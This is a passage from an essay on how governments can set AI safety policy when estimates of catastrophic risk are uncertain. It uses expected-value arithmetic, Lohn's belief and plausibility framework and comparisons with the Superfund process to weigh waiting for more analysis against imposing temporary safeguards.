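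Their deepest objection is political. They argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants to restrict AI has to justify their estimate of the risk. They favour policies that suit a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

One reader commented under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and that claim also needs a causal estimate. The reader added that policies should be helpful if the risk turns out to be high, not only if it is negligible. A government that declines to act is also making an implicit judgement about the probability.

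Superfund puts the burden of proof on the company, since EPA starts with cautious inputs and leaves the company to show that they are too high. Whether AI policy should do the same depends largely on whether releasing a powerful model is more like exercising an ordinary freedom or exposing the neighbours to a chemical, a question that more analysis won't settle.

Others would keep the numbers but separate ignorance from evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts to rate separately the strength of the evidence for and against a catastrophe, with the remainder counted as ignorance. "Belief" is the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, and "plausibility" is everything the evidence doesn't rule out.

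Lohn applies this to a study in which sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn calculates each probability by dividing the evidence for a catastrophe by the total evidence for and against. The table shows one set of answers that would produce those two probabilities.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
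|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

The two groups could agree completely about the evidence for a catastrophe and still differ 250-fold in the probability they assign to it. A manager deciding whether to go on to the next tier might stop if they screened on the sceptics' probability, but would continue if they screened on the sceptics' plausibility.

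But plausibility is high for almost anything that people know little about, so a manager who used it as a screen might never be able to stop. Lohn also acknowledges that different rules for combining experts' answers can give different results, and that the answers are still subjective.

A more precautionary approach does not use probabilities. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of "red lines" for AI to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban certain things outright. Policymakers can apply a ban without estimating the chance of a disaster, but they have to define what it covers, which is harder for a general-purpose technology than for a landmine. Some researchers would combine the two approaches, requiring firm guarantees against a few intolerable events and using probabilities for everything else.

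### When the disagreement matters

Whether people need to agree on a probability depends on the safeguard. Suppose it costs C and would certainly avert a catastrophe with a loss of L. If the catastrophe has probability p, the expected benefit is p × L, so the safeguard pays when:

p > C / L

The table uses an invented loss of $1 trillion and estimates of p from 0.1% to 10% over ten years.

| Cost of the safeguard | C / L | Does it pay? |
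|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.001% | At every estimate |
| $10 billion | 1% | At some estimates |
| $200 billion | 20% | At no estimate |

Even the lowest estimate is 100 times as high as it needs to be to justify the $10 million safeguard. Narrowing the range would be a waste of time for that safeguard and for the $200 billion one. The government has reason to find out more only when deciding on the $10 billion safeguard.

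Even then, the answer has limited value. Suppose that 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10% are equally likely to be the true probability. Their mean is 2.88%, so the safeguard has an expected benefit of $28.8 billion and a net gain of $18.8 billion. Learning the true probability would save the government $9 billion if it were 0.1%, $7 billion if it were 0.3%, and nothing otherwise. The answer is therefore worth $3.2 billion on average.

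The median of those five figures is only 1%, which would make the arguments for and against the safeguard look evenly balanced. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gives a real example of such a spread, treating the inputs as uncertain over several orders of magnitude. Bates calculated a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and thought the risk was more likely than not to be below 3%. Bates warns that means are misleading when uncertainty is this wide. A mean does not show that most of the plausible values are low, but it is still the right figure for calculating an expected loss.

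The formula leaves out a good deal. No safeguard is certain to work, and if it removes only a fraction e of the risk, it pays when:

p > C / (e × L)

If the $10 billion safeguard removes a tenth of the risk, the probability has to be above 10%, the top of the range, for the safeguard to be worth its cost. The $10 million safeguard is still worth its cost at every estimate as long as it removes more than 1% of the risk. If a safeguard increases the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to do, e is negative and the safeguard isn't worth its cost at any probability. In that case the two sides could agree on p and still disagree about the policy.

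People also dispute L. Raising it from $1 trillion to $100 trillion would lower the break-even probability for the $10 billion safeguard from 1% to 0.01%, which is below every estimate. Someone who considers extinction infinitely bad would have to accept any safeguard with any chance of working, whatever it cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell makes it rational to believe in God. The cost of a safeguard is also disputable, because it should include the benefits of AI that a restriction delays. Koessler and colleagues note that company revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

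The estimates may also share a mistaken model. Suppose every forecaster makes the same assumption about how AI will develop and puts the risk between 0.1% and 0.5%. The $10 billion safeguard then looks like a waste of money. But if there is a 1 in 10 chance that the assumption is wrong and the real risk is 20%, the overall probability is at least 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, and the safeguard is worth its cost. Surveying more forecasters would not reveal the mistake, just as a Superfund simulation can't reveal an error in a slope factor that it holds fixed.

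A cheap safeguard can be worth buying even if the original estimates are probably too high. Suppose a government thinks there is a 98% chance that the estimates are baseless and the real risk is zero. The remaining 2% chance of a 0.1% risk gives an overall risk of 0.002%, which is still twice the level needed to justify the $10 million safeguard. This doesn't justify buying every cheap safeguard, because each one leaves less risk for the next to remove.

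### Acting before the analysis is finished

A government could wait while analysts move up the tiers, or it could apply a temporary safeguard and decide later whether to keep it. The table uses the same invented figures to show what the choice depends on. It gives the expected net gain in billions of dollars, assuming that the risk is spread evenly over ten years, that the $10 billion safeguard works fully whenever it is in place, and that one year of analysis reveals the true probability.

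| When the government pays for the safeguard | Adopt it for all ten years | Wait a year, then decide | Apply it for a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the ten years | 18.8 | 19.8 | 21.7 |
| Half at the start, half evenly | 18.8 | 19.6 | 19.9 |
| All at the start | 18.8 | 19.4 | 18.8 |

If the cost is spread evenly, the temporary safeguard is clearly best. It gains about $1.9 billion in the first year, and the government can then drop it if the risk proves low. If the whole cost comes at the start, stopping later saves nothing, and waiting is better.

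These figures make waiting look better than it is, because a year of analysis is very unlikely to settle the probability of an AI catastrophe. If the analysis settled nothing and the cost were spread evenly, a government that waited would be $1.9 billion worse off than one that acted at once.

Superfund has elements of both designs. The tiers only determine how much analysis to do, and EPA says the analysis grows until it "satisfies decision-making needs", which sets no deadline. But EPA's 1991 memorandum also allows early action, and cleanup of the upper Housatonic began before the downstream assessment was finished.

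A government that waits for more analysis before acting needs the more demanding parts of the Superfund approach. Nothing protects people in the meantime, so the first screen has to err on the side of safety and the hazard has to change slowly. The government also needs decision points where an official asks whether more analysis could change the outcome, and a workplan with a schedule it enforces. For AI, the cautious first screen and the slowly changing hazard are the hardest of these conditions to meet.

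To impose temporary safeguards on AI, officials need the legal power to act on incomplete evidence, such as a worrying test result or an incident. They also have to decide whether to act separately from how far to go, as they could have done on the Hudson. The first screen can be cruder, because officials can correct a false alarm by lifting the safeguard.

The choice also affects the developer's incentives. If regulators wait for the analysis before acting, a company that wants to avoid a restriction gains from delays and requests for more studies. If the restriction applies in the meantime, the company has a reason to pay for the analysis and finish it quickly. It still has a reason to produce a low estimate of the risk, so someone independent has to decide when the restriction ends.

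A company can't publish a model's weights temporarily, because it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. It can restrict access to a model on its own servers and restore it a month later, but for weights the temporary safeguard would have to be a delay in publishing them.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that temporary restrictions tend to become permanent and that weak evidence would be enough to start one. A government could partly address this by giving each restriction an expiry date and requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for any renewal. It could also begin with measures that are justified even at the lowest credible estimate of the risk, or that are worth having anyway, such as better protection for hospitals against ransomware. More expensive restrictions would need stronger evidence, and for those, further tiers of analysis might be worth the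 delay.
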